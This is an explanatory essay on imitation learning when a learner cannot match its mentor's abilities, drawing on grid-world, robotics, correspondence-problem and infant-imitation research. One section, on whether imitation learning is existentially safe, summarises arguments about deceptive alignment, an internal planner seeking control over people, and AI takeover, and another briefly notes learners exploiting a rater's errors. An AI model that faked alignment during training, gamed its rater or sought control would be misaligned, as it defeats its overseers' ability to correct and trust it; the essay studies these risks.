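# Learning from a more capable mentor: which actions to copy when abilities differ

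## What a learner can take from a more capable mentor

Imitation learning is the part of machine learning in which an agent, the *learner*, acquires a skill from records of how a *mentor*, an agent that already has the skill, behaves. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (Price and Boutilier, 2003) uses "mentor" for any agent whose behaviour a learner can use, whether or not that agent intends to teach.

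A learner cannot always do what its mentor does, although much imitation theory assumes that it could with enough data and computing power. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives current examples. A humanoid robot has a different body from the person whose movements it copies, and a self-driving car may miss the hand gestures that a human driver reads at an intersection. The learner must then decide how much weight to give each observed action. It cannot decide this from the mentor's skill alone, because the mentor's success may depend on things the learner cannot do or see.

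### One grid, two sets of moves

Price and Boutilier use a ten-by-ten grid without obstacles. Each agent starts in the upper-left corner, heads for a goal in the lower-right corner, and returns to the start when it gets there. The mentor can move north, south, east and west. The learner can move north, south, north-east and south-west. To get one cell east, the learner has to go north-east and then south (or, in the top row, south and then north-east). The goal is nine cells east and nine cells south of the start, so the mentor needs 18 moves. The learner needs 27 moves, nine north-east to cross the grid and 18 south, because each north-east move also takes it up a row.

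Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process. A *state* is a situation the agent can be in, here one of the hundred cells. An *action* is something the agent can do there. The *transition probability* Pr(s, a, t) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state t. For a given state and action, these chances add up to 1. In Price and Boutilier's grid, each move has a 5 per cent chance of going astray. The *reward* R(s) is the number the agent receives for being in state s; let it be 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else.

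A *policy* assigns an action to every state. The *value* of a state under a policy is the sum of the rewards that the agent can expect from there on, with each reward shrunk by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. An optimal policy gives every state the highest value it can have, and those highest values satisfy the *Bellman equation*:

V(s) = R(s) + γ max_a Σ_t Pr(s, a, t) V(t)

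A state's value is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the best available action leads. A *Bellman backup* calculates this sum from the current estimates and stores the result as the state's new estimate. Repeated backups over all states converge on the optimal values. An action's *Q-value* is the same sum calculated for that action instead of the best one.

With no noise, γ set to 0.9, and a run that ends at the goal, the goal is worth 1. The cell to the west of the goal is worth 0.9 to the mentor, which can step east. The same cell is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to the learner, which has to go north-east and then south. The gap is wider at the start, which is worth 0.9¹⁸, about 0.150, to the mentor and 0.9²⁷, about 0.058, to the learner. A state's value depends on which agent is in it, because the maximum in the equation is taken over that agent's actions.

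*Reinforcement learning* is the task of finding a good policy without knowing the transition probabilities in advance. The agent has to try actions and see where they lead, which is slow. A mentor can shorten the search.

### Policies, rewards, movements and probabilities

*Behavioural cloning* treats imitation as prediction. The learner fits a function from states to actions using a *demonstration*, a record of states and the actions the mentor took in them. On the grid, it would learn to output "east", an action it cannot take. Even when the learner can take the same actions as the mentor, small errors lead it into states the mentor never visited, and the errors compound.

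*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would explain the mentor's behaviour, then trains the learner to optimise that reward with its own actions. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues set this up as a game in which one player picks the reward function that makes the learner fall furthest short of the mentor, and the other picks the policy that minimises the shortfall. On the grid, a learner that inferred that the lower-right corner was the goal could find its own 27-move route.

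*Observation-only imitation* uses a record of the mentor's states without its actions. Price and Boutilier observed in *Implicit Imitation in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (1999) that a mentor in a noisy grid may try to go north and end up east. An onlooker sees only where it went. In their method, *implicit imitation*, the learner uses the information these movements give about the world to improve its value estimates, and it need not copy the mentor. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, use "implicit imitation" for all learning from states alone, but the narrower sense is the useful one here.

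*Distillation* trains one model on the outputs or output probabilities of another, and developers of language models use it to train small models on large ones. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis contrast it with ordinary imitation using the example of a car at a crossroads. An imitator receives only the answer "turn right", while a distilled student receives all the teacher's probabilities, such as 80 per cent right and 20 per cent left, and tries to match them.

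The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* is the usual measure of such a match. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outcomes x. It is zero when P and Q are identical and infinite if any outcome has positive probability under P but zero probability under Q. Swapping P and Q generally changes the result.

Price and Boutilier use the KL divergence to guess the mentor's unseen action: the learner picks whichever of its own actions has the most similar outcomes. Some action always comes out closest, even when none is close. Suppose every move reaches its intended cell 95 per cent of the time and the rest spreads evenly over the other eight cells within reach. Each of the learner's four actions then diverges from the mentor's east move by the same amount, about 4.7 in natural logarithms. North-east does no better than south-west, since the measure has no notion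 of one cell lying near another. (The formula that Price and Boutilier print is strictly the cross-entropy, which picks the same action as the KL divergence if the learner's actions are equally noisy but need not do so otherwise.)

### How the two can differ

In the grid, the mentor has moves that the learner lacks. The difference can be less clear-cut between robots. In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, Cao and Sadigh (2021) consider a robot arm with three degrees of freedom that has to learn partly from an arm with seven.

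The same action can also have different effects for two agents. In another of Price and Boutilier's experiments, the mentor and learner both move north, south, east and west, but the learner's grid contains obstacles that the mentor's does not, and moving into an obstacle leaves the learner where it was. They regard this as ultimately the same problem as a missing action. It is harder to notice, though, because the learner can still issue a valid command. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues point out that wear and manufacturing faults can produce such differences even between two robots of the same make and model.

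A mentor may act on information that the learner does not have. Engineers who build walking robots often train an expert policy in simulation, where it can use information that the real robot's sensors do not supply. On the grid, a pit might change place on every run and be visible only to the mentor. The mentor's record would then show safe journeys with occasional detours that nothing in the learner's view could explain. Price and Boutilier cite 1997 work by Scheffer, Greiner and Darken, which found that learning from a perfect oracle can be disastrous because the oracle's example draws the learner away from safer policies that do not need the extra perception.

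The remaining difference is in which policies the learner can represent. Suppose the learner has the same four moves as the mentor but can store only one action per row. If the mentor goes east along the top row and then south down the last column, it uses both actions in the top row. A learner that stores the more common action for that row will go east, reach the corner and stay there. It cannot copy this mentor, but it can do just as well with another policy, south in the first nine rows and east in the tenth, which also takes 18 moves.

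Espinosa-Dice and colleagues call all such cases *misspecification*, meaning that the mentor's policy lies outside the set of policies the learner can adopt. They separate the resulting error from errors due to too few demonstrations or an imperfect search, which more data or computation can reduce. More data or computation can't reduce misspecification error. Grouping the cases suits their proofs, but the cases differ for a learner choosing what to do next. A learner that lacks an action can look for an alternative, while one that lacks information may not know when it needs one.

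### Confidence, competence and feasibility

The weight a learner gives to an imitated action has to depend on how well the learner knows what the mentor does, how good that behaviour is for the learner's purposes, and whether the learner can reproduce it.

*Confidence* is how certain the learner is about its model of the mentor, given the data. In Price and Boutilier's method, the learner counts the mentor's transitions out of each state and treats its model as uncertain where the counts are small. Some robotics papers that Cao and Sadigh review instead use "confidence" for a score of how close a demonstration is to optimal.

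That quality is *competence*: how well the mentor's behaviour serves the goal by which the learner's designer judges the learner. Price and Boutilier compute it by combining the mentor's movements with the learner's rewards:

V_m(s) = R_o(s) + γ Σ_t Pr_m(s, t) V_m(t)

Here Pr_m(s, t) is the chance that the mentor goes from s to t, and R_o is the reward function of the learner, or "observer". A mentor that is expert at its own task can score badly on this measure. Cao and Sadigh add that the best behaviour depends on the agent's body. They compare three cars that must drive round an obstacle to a goal. One can turn freely, one can turn only at right angles, and one cannot turn at all, so the best route differs for each.

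*Feasibility* concerns the learner's own actions. Cao and Sadigh call a change from one state to another feasible if the learner has some action that produces it with a probability above zero. Price and Boutilier use a stricter definition, which requires an action that leads to every possible next state with the same probability as the mentor's. The difference matters when actions have random outcomes. If a gust could push the learner one cell east, Cao and Sadigh's definition would make "east" feasible, even though the learner could never rely on moving there.

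A high score on one of these criteria does not imply a high score on the others. Suppose the learner has watched the mentor cross the top row a thousand times on the way to their common goal. It is very confident about the mentor's route, which is as short as the mentor's moves allow, but it cannot make any of those eastward moves itself. If it assumes it can, it values the start at 0.150 when the most it can attain is 0.058, and watching the mentor more will only make it more confident in that wrong value. Price and Boutilier found that a learner in this position kept returning to the overvalued cells and in the long run did worse than a learner with no mentor.

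If the mentor's goal is instead in the upper-right corner, the mentor walks north up the last column. The learner has seen these moves many times and can copy them exactly, but each one takes it further from its own goal. A different problem arises in a cell in the middle of the grid that the mentor hardly ever enters, where the learner once saw it go south. The learner can also move south, and doing so leads towards the goal, but after one sighting it cannot tell whether the mentor chose that move or noise caused it.

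Cao and Sadigh conclude that a demonstration helps only if neither its feasibility nor its optimality is low. This is a sensible rule for discarding data, but it is too strict about feasibility if the learner can find a *bridge*, a short sequence of its own actions that rejoins the mentor's path. Moving north-east and then south is a bridge for every eastward step below the top row, so the mentor's route is a good guide even though the learner cannot copy it exactly. *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (2021) describes the reverse problem, in which demonstrations are feasible for the learner but not optimal, especially when the demonstrator is more restricted than the learner. For example, a learner that could move in all eight directions could copy a mentor with the skewed moves step for step, but it would take 27 steps to reach a goal nine diagonal steps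 away.

### From small grids to deep networks

Price and Boutilier's 1999 model assumed feasibility, meaning that the learner could perform every action of the mentor with the same effects, so the learner had to estimate only confidence and competence. They dropped this assumption in *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning in Agents with Heterogeneous Actions* (2001). They pointed out that confidence estimates do not remove the influence of a mentor whose actions the learner cannot perform, and they added a separate test for such actions and a search for bridges. Their practical example was a newly upgraded group of lifts whose controller learns from the controller it replaces. The 2003 paper gives the full account. In the same year, in *A Bayesian Approach to Imitation in Reinforcement Learning*, they recast the model so that the learner combines prior knowledge, its own experience and its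 observations of the mentor in one estimate.

The main experiments used small grids, with a table entry for every state. The learner could see the mentor's state at all times and knew its own reward function beforehand. In *Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning in Heterogeneous Action Settings*, Chrysomallis, Chalkiadakis and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to neural networks, which can handle state spaces too large for a table. They write that virtually every other approach to imitation still assumes a shared set of actions, with the 2001 paper as the exception. That may hold for implicit imitation in reinforcement learning, but it is too sweeping for imitation in general, because Cao and Sadigh had already studied robots whose bodies differ from their demonstrators', drawing on older robotics research on how to match one body's movements to another's.

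## Choosing whether to copy actions, effects or goals

A learner that cannot repeat its mentor's behaviour must decide what counts as copying it. On the grid, a learner that cannot step east can reproduce the effect of that step with a bridge, or it can ignore the mentor's route and find its own way to the goal. The choice between copying actions, effects and goals hardly matters when both agents have the same body and are in the same situation. When their bodies differ, the learner may have to give up matching the mentor in one of these respects to match it in another.

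### The correspondence problem

Researchers who study imitation in animals and robots call the task of relating one body's behaviour to another's the *correspondence problem*. In *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn describe a mentor's behaviour as leading from a starting state through a series of subgoals. The learner must find actions of its own that lead from a corresponding start through corresponding subgoals. Even between two people, it is an open question what corresponds to what. A child facing a teacher who raises her left arm could raise the left arm too, or the right arm, as in a mirror. If the teacher unwraps a chocolate without tearing the paper, it is unclear whether the child must also leave the paper intact to copy her well.

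Nehaniv and Dautenhahn define a correspondence as two sets of pairs. The set Φ pairs states of the mentor with states of the learner, and the set Ψ pairs sequences of the mentor's actions with sequences of the learner's. The two sets must fit together:

if (x, y) ∈ Φ and (s, t) ∈ Ψ, then (xs, yt) ∈ Φ

Here xs is the state the mentor reaches by performing s in state x, and yt is the state the learner reaches by performing t in state y. The definition requires corresponding actions that begin in corresponding states to end in corresponding states. On the grid, leaving aside noise and the edges, Φ can pair each cell with itself and Ψ can pair "east" with "north-east, south". The definition uses sequences because the learner may need several actions to match one of the mentor's. It also allows a correspondence to cover only part of the behaviour. A robot without legs can copy a person's wave,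 and dolphins in experiments by Louis Herman used their tails to copy people's leg movements.

Many correspondences can satisfy this condition, so the learner or its designer needs a way to rank the resulting copies. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn divide the mentor's behaviour into pieces, apply an error measure to the two agents' states and actions at each piece, and add up the errors. The learner is aiming at *mimicry* if the measure depends only on actions, *emulation* if it depends only on states, and *goal emulation* if only the final goal counts.

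With their colleague Aris Alissandrakis, they tried different measures on simulated chess pieces that imitated one another, and the choice of measure strongly affected what the imitators did. Suppose a queen moves straight up the board from a1 to a4. A knight can get to a4 in three moves, but only through b3 and c5, which takes it two files away from the queen's line. A bishop can never get to a4, because the square is the wrong colour, but it can go to b2 and then a3 without ever being more than one square from the line. Whether the knight or the bishop is the better imitator depends on whether the destination or the path matters, and the queen's move alone does not settle that. In *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues took the same approach to physical effects, with a system that turns recordings of a human demonstrator into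 actions for robots with different bodies.

### The robot that can only stack slowly

A designer may skip this choice and use a standard statistical measure of similarity. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes what can then go wrong in *Against mimicry*, an essay hosted on Arbital. He considers a "copycat" AI, which predicts what its user would do and does that. The approach is attractive because the AI would never do anything the user wouldn't, which would rule out most catastrophes in an easily understood way. His main objection is that even a machine with many superhuman abilities may be unable to match a person in others.

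In Christiano's example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95 per cent of trials, in about 3 seconds, and the pile collapses in the other 5 per cent. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does. He claims that by many natural definitions the robot imitates the person best if it fails every time. He gives three such definitions: the chance that the two do the same thing, the KL divergence between their behaviours, and the difficulty of telling them apart.

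To check the claim, let q be the probability that the robot fails and 1 − q the probability that it stacks slowly.

| Measure | Never fails (q = 0) | Fails as often as the person (q = 0.05) | Always fails (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that robot and person do the same thing | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| KL divergence of robot from person | infinite | infinite | 3.00 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.693 | 0.658 | 0.593 |
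| Total variation distance | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Earth mover's distance (slow stacking 1 from fast, failure 10 from either) | 1.45 | 0.95 | 9.5 |

Failing is the only outcome they share, so they match with probability 0.05q, which is highest when the robot always fails (q = 1). The KL divergence of the robot from the person is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because the person never does. If the robot always fails, the divergence is ln 20, or about 3.0 *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms.

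When behavioural cloning fits probabilities to demonstrations, it minimises the KL divergence in the other direction, of the person from the robot. That divergence is infinite for every q, because the person usually does something the robot never does. If the software avoids infinities by giving every outcome a tiny fixed minimum probability, the part that depends on q is −0.05 ln q, which is also lowest when the robot fails as often as it can.

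Whether the claim about telling them apart holds depends on the measure. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from an even mixture of them. It equals the information that one trial gives about whether the robot or the person produced it, if both are equally likely beforehand. It falls steadily as q rises, so Christiano is right on this measure. The *total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and it determines how often the best possible judge would guess correctly. It is 0.95 for every q from 0.05 to 1. After one trial, the judge would be right 97.5 per cent of the time about a robot that always fails, and just as often about a robot that stacks slowly 95 per cent of the time. The two robots remain equally easy to tell from the person after more trials, because only an unbroken run of failures could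 have come from either the person or the robot. On this measure, the useless robot and the useful one are equally good imitators.

The *earth mover's distance* can separate them. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, given a distance between each pair of outcomes. In the table, slow stacking is much closer to fast stacking than failure is, so the best imitator stacks slowly 95 per cent of the time. But the designer had to supply those distances, which amounts to choosing Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's error measure. The best imitator also still fails in 5 per cent of trials, because matching the person's results includes matching their failures.

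### Maximising a score

The user wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, but never stacks them slowly themselves. Christiano therefore resorts to having the robot maximise either the quality of the outcome, as in inverse reinforcement learning, or a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, the robot's average score is 1 − q, where q is its probability of failure. The robot with the highest average score never fails, and it succeeds more often than the person.

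This works only if the score is right. Suppose each second of stacking loses c points and a collapse scores 0. Slow stacking then scores 1 − 10c, so it beats failure only if c is below 0.1. The demonstrations contain little information about c, because the person never had to choose between stacking slowly and not stacking at all. A robot that inferred too high a value for c would go back to failing. Ratings have a different weakness, because a learner that searches for highly rated actions may find some that exploit the rater's errors.

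Christiano considers maximisation a sensible response and the only one that researchers really understand, but he would like to avoid its problems and thinks it is worth trying to repair direct imitation. He later mentioned "meeting halfway", in which the mentor also adapts to the learner, and penalising the learner for moving too far, in KL divergence, from an attempted imitation. In the block-stacking case, this penalty could discourage useful improvement. If the attempted imitation fails 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise stacks slowly, switching to a policy that stacks slowly 95 per cent of the time gives a divergence of about 6.4 nats, and the divergence is infinite if the attempted imitation always fails.

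A simple remedy for an ordinary robot is to have the person operate it by remote control, so that every demonstration is something the robot's body can do. Christiano later wrote that he had mostly been thinking of an *amplified* overseer, a person who works with AI assistants and can do more than a person alone. He had suggested such a mentor in the essay to answer the objection that people are bad at many of the tasks they might want to hand over. If a new model learns to imitate the whole team, and its copies then assist in a stronger team, the mentor keeps improving, and eventually a model of limited size can no longer match it. Remote control doesn't help here because the limit is what the model can represent.

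### Whether an accurate imitator would be safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced system trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. They reason that such a system will probably imitate people well. A system that took control and let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation and easy to tell from a person, because no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept its extinction if they did.

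This last step assumes the accuracy that Christiano doubts. His example does not refute their conclusion, since the robot that always fails is useless but does only things that people sometimes do. Training that fits probabilities to human data gives a weaker assurance, because it penalises a model heavily for leaving out things people do but only lightly for adding things they don't. Suppose a model behaves exactly like a person 99 per cent of the time and does something no person would do in the remaining 1 per cent. The KL divergence of the person from the model is only −ln 0.99, about 0.01 nats, but over 1,000 independent decisions the model is almost certain to do something inhuman. Scattered errors would be unlikely to add up to a seizure of power, which would take a long series of well-aimed actions. The danger would come from errors that something inside the system directed towards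 a goal.

Most of the six arguments that Cohen and Hutter try to rebut involve a part of the imitator that plans or pursues goals. They attribute one to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who argues that a system that can simulate people making plans must contain a planner, and that this planner will favour gaining control over people because such control is useful. They reply that the planner would only compute a plan, and that nobody has shown why any part of the imitator would carry it out. They adapt another argument from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on *deceptive alignment*, in which a goal-directed part of a neural network imitates people faithfully during training so that its goals stay unchanged, then departs from human behaviour after deployment. Cohen and Hutter answer that during training this part would only approve the output of another part that models people,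 so training would tend to replace it with something more useful. They admit that this argument is not conclusive.

They also discuss David Krueger's worry that "achieve X optimally" is often a simpler description of behaviour than "achieve X as a human would", so a learner might adopt it. They reply that no person has ever pursued a goal by first taking over the world to guarantee success, and that a capable predictor would notice this difference between optimal and human behaviour. The reply is persuasive when applied to a system that already predicts people well.

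Cohen and Hutter's argument is less reassuring about systems that are capable but inaccurate. Notes posted by Eli, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, include an argument that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it is easier to build a program that beats a great Go player than one whose games a scholar could not tell from that player's. Similarly, a person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. If that is right, an AI system could become dangerous before it became accurate enough for Cohen and Hutter's argument to apply. Their argument also does not cover Christiano's two departures from plain imitation. A learner that maximises a score no longer aims to be indistinguishable from a person, and facts about what humans have done are weaker evidence about an amplified overseer.

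### Guarantees for learners that cannot match the mentor

If the learner cannot adopt the mentor's policy, the natural target is the best policy it can adopt. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues studied how hard that policy is to find. They first asked how many demonstrations it takes if computing time is free. Their answer is a tournament, which compares every pair of policies open to the learner and selects the one whose distribution of states and actions comes closest to the mentor's. With enough demonstrations, the learner's shortfall in value is at most

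(3 / (1 − γ)) × min_π ‖d^π − d^E‖₁

where d^π and d^E are the distributions that the learner's policy π and the mentor produce, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between them. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), so the guarantee means something only if the distance is below a third. In the block-stacking case, treating each outcome as an action, it is 1.9 for every q from 0.05 up, twice the total variation distance. The tournament could therefore pick the robot that always fails without breaking the guarantee.

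The tournament is also impractical for neural networks, because there are far too many pairs to compare. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use a result by Jia and colleagues to show that no method is fast in general. For tasks with H steps and two actions at each step, there are cases in which a learner needs a number of queries proportional to the number of policies it can choose from, which can be as large as 2^H, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 steps. This holds even if the learner can ask how valuable any action would be for the mentor.

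A fast method therefore needs some assumption about the task. Theirs concerns how much the learner's limits hold back its improvement. The *advantage* A(s, a) of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state under the current policy, or how much better it would be to take that action once and then carry on as before. They define the *policy completeness error* as

ε_Π = max over π, r of { E_s[max_a A(s, a)] − max_π′ E_s[A(s, π′(s))] }

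where E_s is an average over the states the mentor visits, r is any reward function under consideration, and π and π′ are policies the learner can adopt. The first term is the best improvement that any action could bring. The second is the best improvement within the learner's reach. The error can be zero even if the learner cannot copy the mentor, as long as it has an equally good alternative.

Their algorithm alternates between updating the reward function and improving the policy from chosen starting states. With unlimited demonstrations, its shortfall over H steps is at most

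H ε_Π + H² ε + H √(ln|R| / n)

Here ε is the error in each policy search, |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration and n is the number of rounds. More computation shrinks the last two terms. The first term remains, but it grows only in proportion to H, whereas behavioural cloning's errors can grow with H².

The guarantee depends on which reward functions the designer includes. Suppose the only one gives full reward for stacking the blocks at either speed. The robot then has an action as good as the person's, and the policy completeness error is zero. If the designer adds one that rewards only fast stacking, the error rises to 1 and the robot's worst-case shortfall is 0.95 whatever it does. The broader set covers more of what the user might care about, but it leaves the method no basis for choosing slow stacking over failing.

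Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also studied which states the learner should start practising from. Earlier methods saved time by starting practice runs from states in the mentor's demonstrations, but this wastes effort if the learner cannot reach those states. For example, a humanoid robot might learn to finish a dunk when a simulator places it near the basketball rim, but it would do better to practise a layup if it cannot jump that high. They prove that adding starting states from a less skilled agent with the learner's own abilities, such as another robot with the same body, can help. The benefit depends on how well those states cover the ones that the learner's best attainable policy would visit.

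One experiment tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, where a barrier across the mentor's route forced the learner to find another way. Of the methods that trained the learner in the maze, only the one that started from attainable states solved the task. In other tests, the learner's limb lengths and joint ranges differed from the mentor's, so it could not start from the mentor's states without changing shape. Starting from attainable states again sped up learning compared with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. However, the starting states in these experiments came from the best policy available to the learner, which a designer would not normally have in advance. Policy completeness also does not reflect whether a learner can recover from a mistake, so the theory misses the danger of tasks in which a single mistake cannot be undone.

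### When the mentor's method matters

A learner that can reach the goal its own way still has to decide whether the mentor had a good reason for doing it differently. In the 1980s the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff showed 14-month-old infants an adult who switched on a lamp with her forehead. A week later about two-thirds of them did the same, though using a hand would have been easier. Gergely, Bekkering and Király, in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, proposed that infants copy an odd action only if it seems the most rational one available. In the version that *Nature* published in 2002, some infants saw the adult use her forehead while her hands lay free on the table, and others saw her do it while she held a blanket around herself. Of the 13 infants who saw free hands, 69 per cent copied the head movement, against 21 per cent of the 14 who saw occupied hands.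 All the infants in both groups also used their hands.

On this account, an infant who sees an adult use her forehead when her hands are free infers that the forehead must have some advantage. If her hands are occupied, that is enough to explain the movement. The inference is sound whether or not infants make it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a learner thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the lamp works only with the forehead. Suppose also that, if a hand would work too, an adult would still use her forehead 5 per cent of the time when her hands were free and 95 per cent of the time when they were occupied. After seeing the head movement, the learner should put the chance that the forehead is necessary at 83 per cent if the adult's hands were free and 21 per cent if they were occupied. An artificial learner could use the same rule, but it would need to know what else the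 mentor could have done, and a record of the mentor's states and actions may not include that information.

Markus Paulus and colleagues doubt that infants reason this way, and argue that infants copy movements that fit their own motor abilities. An infant who leans forward usually puts both hands on the table for support, as the adult with free hands did. Paulus's group also had the adult rest each hand on a ball on the table, according to a review in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017). Her hands were occupied but still in the supporting position, and infants often copied her. *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* (Buttelmann and Zmyj, 2012) replied that the group's later results have other possible explanations.

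Infants may have copied the head movement less often when the adult's hands were occupied because the blanket distracted them. In *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert and colleagues (2012) first reproduced the original difference, with 10 of 14 infants copying the movement when the adult's hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were occupied. When another group got used to the blanket beforehand, 11 of 15 infants copied the movement even though the adult's hands were occupied. This is hard to reconcile with the rational account, because the adult's occupied hands still explained why she used her head. Heimann and colleagues found no significant difference between visible and covered hands in two studies with 63 children. This is weaker evidence against the effect, because their laboratory study had only ten children in the visible-hands group and the adult did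 not pretend to be cold to explain the blanket, as the adult in the original experiment had.

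## Weighing the mentor's evidence against the learner's own

A learner that uses the effects of the mentor's actions has evidence about any state from both where its own actions have led from there and where it has seen the mentor go. Early in training, the mentor's record is often better. If a learner has visited a state 40 times and tried four actions equally often, it has ten results for each action, while 40 visits by a mentor that always acts the same way there give 40 results for one action. But in a state that the mentor rarely enters, the learner's own record may be much better.

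Price and Boutilier developed a way for the learner to choose between the mentor's evidence and its own in each state. It relies on their original assumption that the learner can do whatever the mentor does, and also requires that neither agent interferes with the other.

### The mentor's move as an extra action

The learner counts the mentor's moves and estimates Pr_m(s, t) as the share of moves from s that led to t. It keeps similar counts for each of its own actions. Every count starts at a small positive number, the *prior count*, so the learner has an estimate before it has any data. If the prior counts are all equal, the learner treats an untried action as equally likely to lead to any cell within reach.

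The learner then adds the mentor's move to the Bellman equation as if it were one more action:

V(s) = R_o(s) + γ max{ max_a Σ_t Pr_o(s, a, t) V(t), Σ_t Pr_m(s, t) V(t) }

Price and Boutilier call an update with this equation an *augmented backup*. If the learner knew all the probabilities exactly, the extra term would change nothing, because one of the learner's own actions has the same effect as the mentor's move. The term matters while the learner's estimates are poor. Suppose one of the nine cells within reach is worth 1 and the others are worth nothing. With γ set to 0.9, an action the learner has never tried is worth 0.9 × 1/9, or 0.1. If the learner has seen the mentor step into the valuable cell almost every time, the extra term is worth almost 0.9. Further backups pass this value on to the cells that lead there, so the learner knows where to go before it knows which of its actions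 will take it there.

Like V_m, the extra term uses the learner's own rewards. But V_m assumes that the learner follows the mentor forever, so for an equally able learner it is only a lower bound on the best value the learner can achieve. The extra term assumes that the learner follows the mentor for one step and then does whatever is best for itself. The augmented backup therefore lets the learner follow a mentor with a different goal for part of the way and then leave the mentor's route.

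Price and Boutilier added these backups to *prioritised sweeping*, Moore and Atkeson's 1993 algorithm. After each experience, the algorithm updates the state involved and then performs a fixed number of backups on the states whose values are likely to change most as a result. Their learner also performs a backup whenever it sees the mentor leave a state, which concentrates its computation on the states the mentor visits. They started all Q-values at zero, so that cells on the mentor's route looked better than cells the learner knew nothing about.

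When the mentor's move looks best, the learner takes whichever of its own actions is closest to it by KL divergence. Early in training, it may choose the wrong action because it has little data on its own actions. It therefore acts at random a fraction ε of the time, reducing ε as it learns. This exploration eventually corrects the mistake. It also lets a learner as able as its mentor reach the same optimal policy without the mentor, but the mentor helps it get there sooner.

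### Allowing for small samples

The augmented backup does not account for how much data supports each estimate. If the learner has seen the mentor in a state only once or twice, or never, its estimate of the value of the mentor's move may be far too high. The learner cannot make the mentor revisit the state, so the error can last a long time.

Price and Boutilier penalise each estimate for its uncertainty. The learner subtracts c standard deviations from the estimated value of its own best action, and does the same for the mentor's action. The designer chooses c. The results are lower bounds, and the learner uses whichever source has the higher one. It then stores that source's original estimate, without the penalty, as the value of the state.

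The standard deviation depends on the counts. Suppose an action can lead to two states, with counts α and β. The estimated probability of reaching the first state is α/(α+β), and the variance of that estimate is

αβ / ((α+β)²(α+β+1))

This is the variance of a *Beta distribution*, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability estimated from counts. (With more than two possible next states, the corresponding distribution is the *Dirichlet distribution*.) The 2003 paper has (α+β)/((α+β)² + (α+β+1)) instead, which is evidently a misprint because it gives the same variance regardless of how the results divide between the two states.

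If the first state is worth 1 and the second is worth 0, the standard deviation of the action's value is γ times the square root of the variance. The table shows two cases with γ = 0.9, c = 2 and no reward in the starting state.

| Case | Source | Counts | Estimated value | Standard deviation | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar to the mentor | Learner | 3 and 1 | 0.675 | 0.174 | 0.326 |
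| Familiar to the mentor | Mentor | 36 and 4 | 0.810 | 0.042 | 0.726 |
| Familiar to the learner | Learner | 24 and 36 | 0.360 | 0.056 | 0.247 |
| Familiar to the learner | Mentor | 2 and 1 | 0.600 | 0.212 | 0.176 |

In the first case, the learner uses the mentor's move and values the state at 0.81. In the second, the mentor's move has the higher estimated value, but the learner rejects it because three counts are too few to outweigh 60. The learner therefore values the state at 0.36.

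By Chebyshev's inequality, at least 1 − 1/c² of any distribution lies within c standard deviations of its mean, which is 75 per cent for c = 2 and 96 per cent for c = 5. Price and Boutilier use it because distributions based on small counts can be far from the bell curve that more precise rules require.

Their formula for combining the variances wrongly treats the estimated probabilities as independent, although they must add up to 1. The error does not show up when the two next states are worth 1 and 0. If they are worth 10 and 9 instead, the true standard deviation is the same, because the difference between them is still 1, but the formula gives a value about 13 times as large. A learner using it would be too wary of whichever source had less data.

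The test also does not measure the mentor's competence. Suppose the learner's own action has counts of 3 and 1, as in the first case, but the mentor has reached the good state 200 times and the bad one 200 times. The mentor's move is worth 0.45, against 0.675 for the learner's action, but the mentor's larger sample gives its move a lower bound of 0.405, above the learner's 0.326. The learner will therefore lower its estimate of the state's value and prefer whichever action looks most like the mentor's. If the learner's action keeps succeeding at the same rate, counts of 6 and 2 are enough to reverse the decision, but the learner may have to rely on random exploration to get them.

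### Traps, mazes and several mentors

Price and Boutilier tested the method on grids where both the mentor and the learner could move north, south, east and west. They compared each learner with a control that had no mentor, and averaged the results over ten runs. On an open ten-by-ten grid, where 10 per cent of moves went astray, the learner improved much faster than the control. Its advantage was larger on a 13-by-13 grid. The number of states to explore grows faster than the length of the best route, so a mentor saves more time on a larger grid. When 40 per cent of moves went astray, the advantage was smaller but still present.

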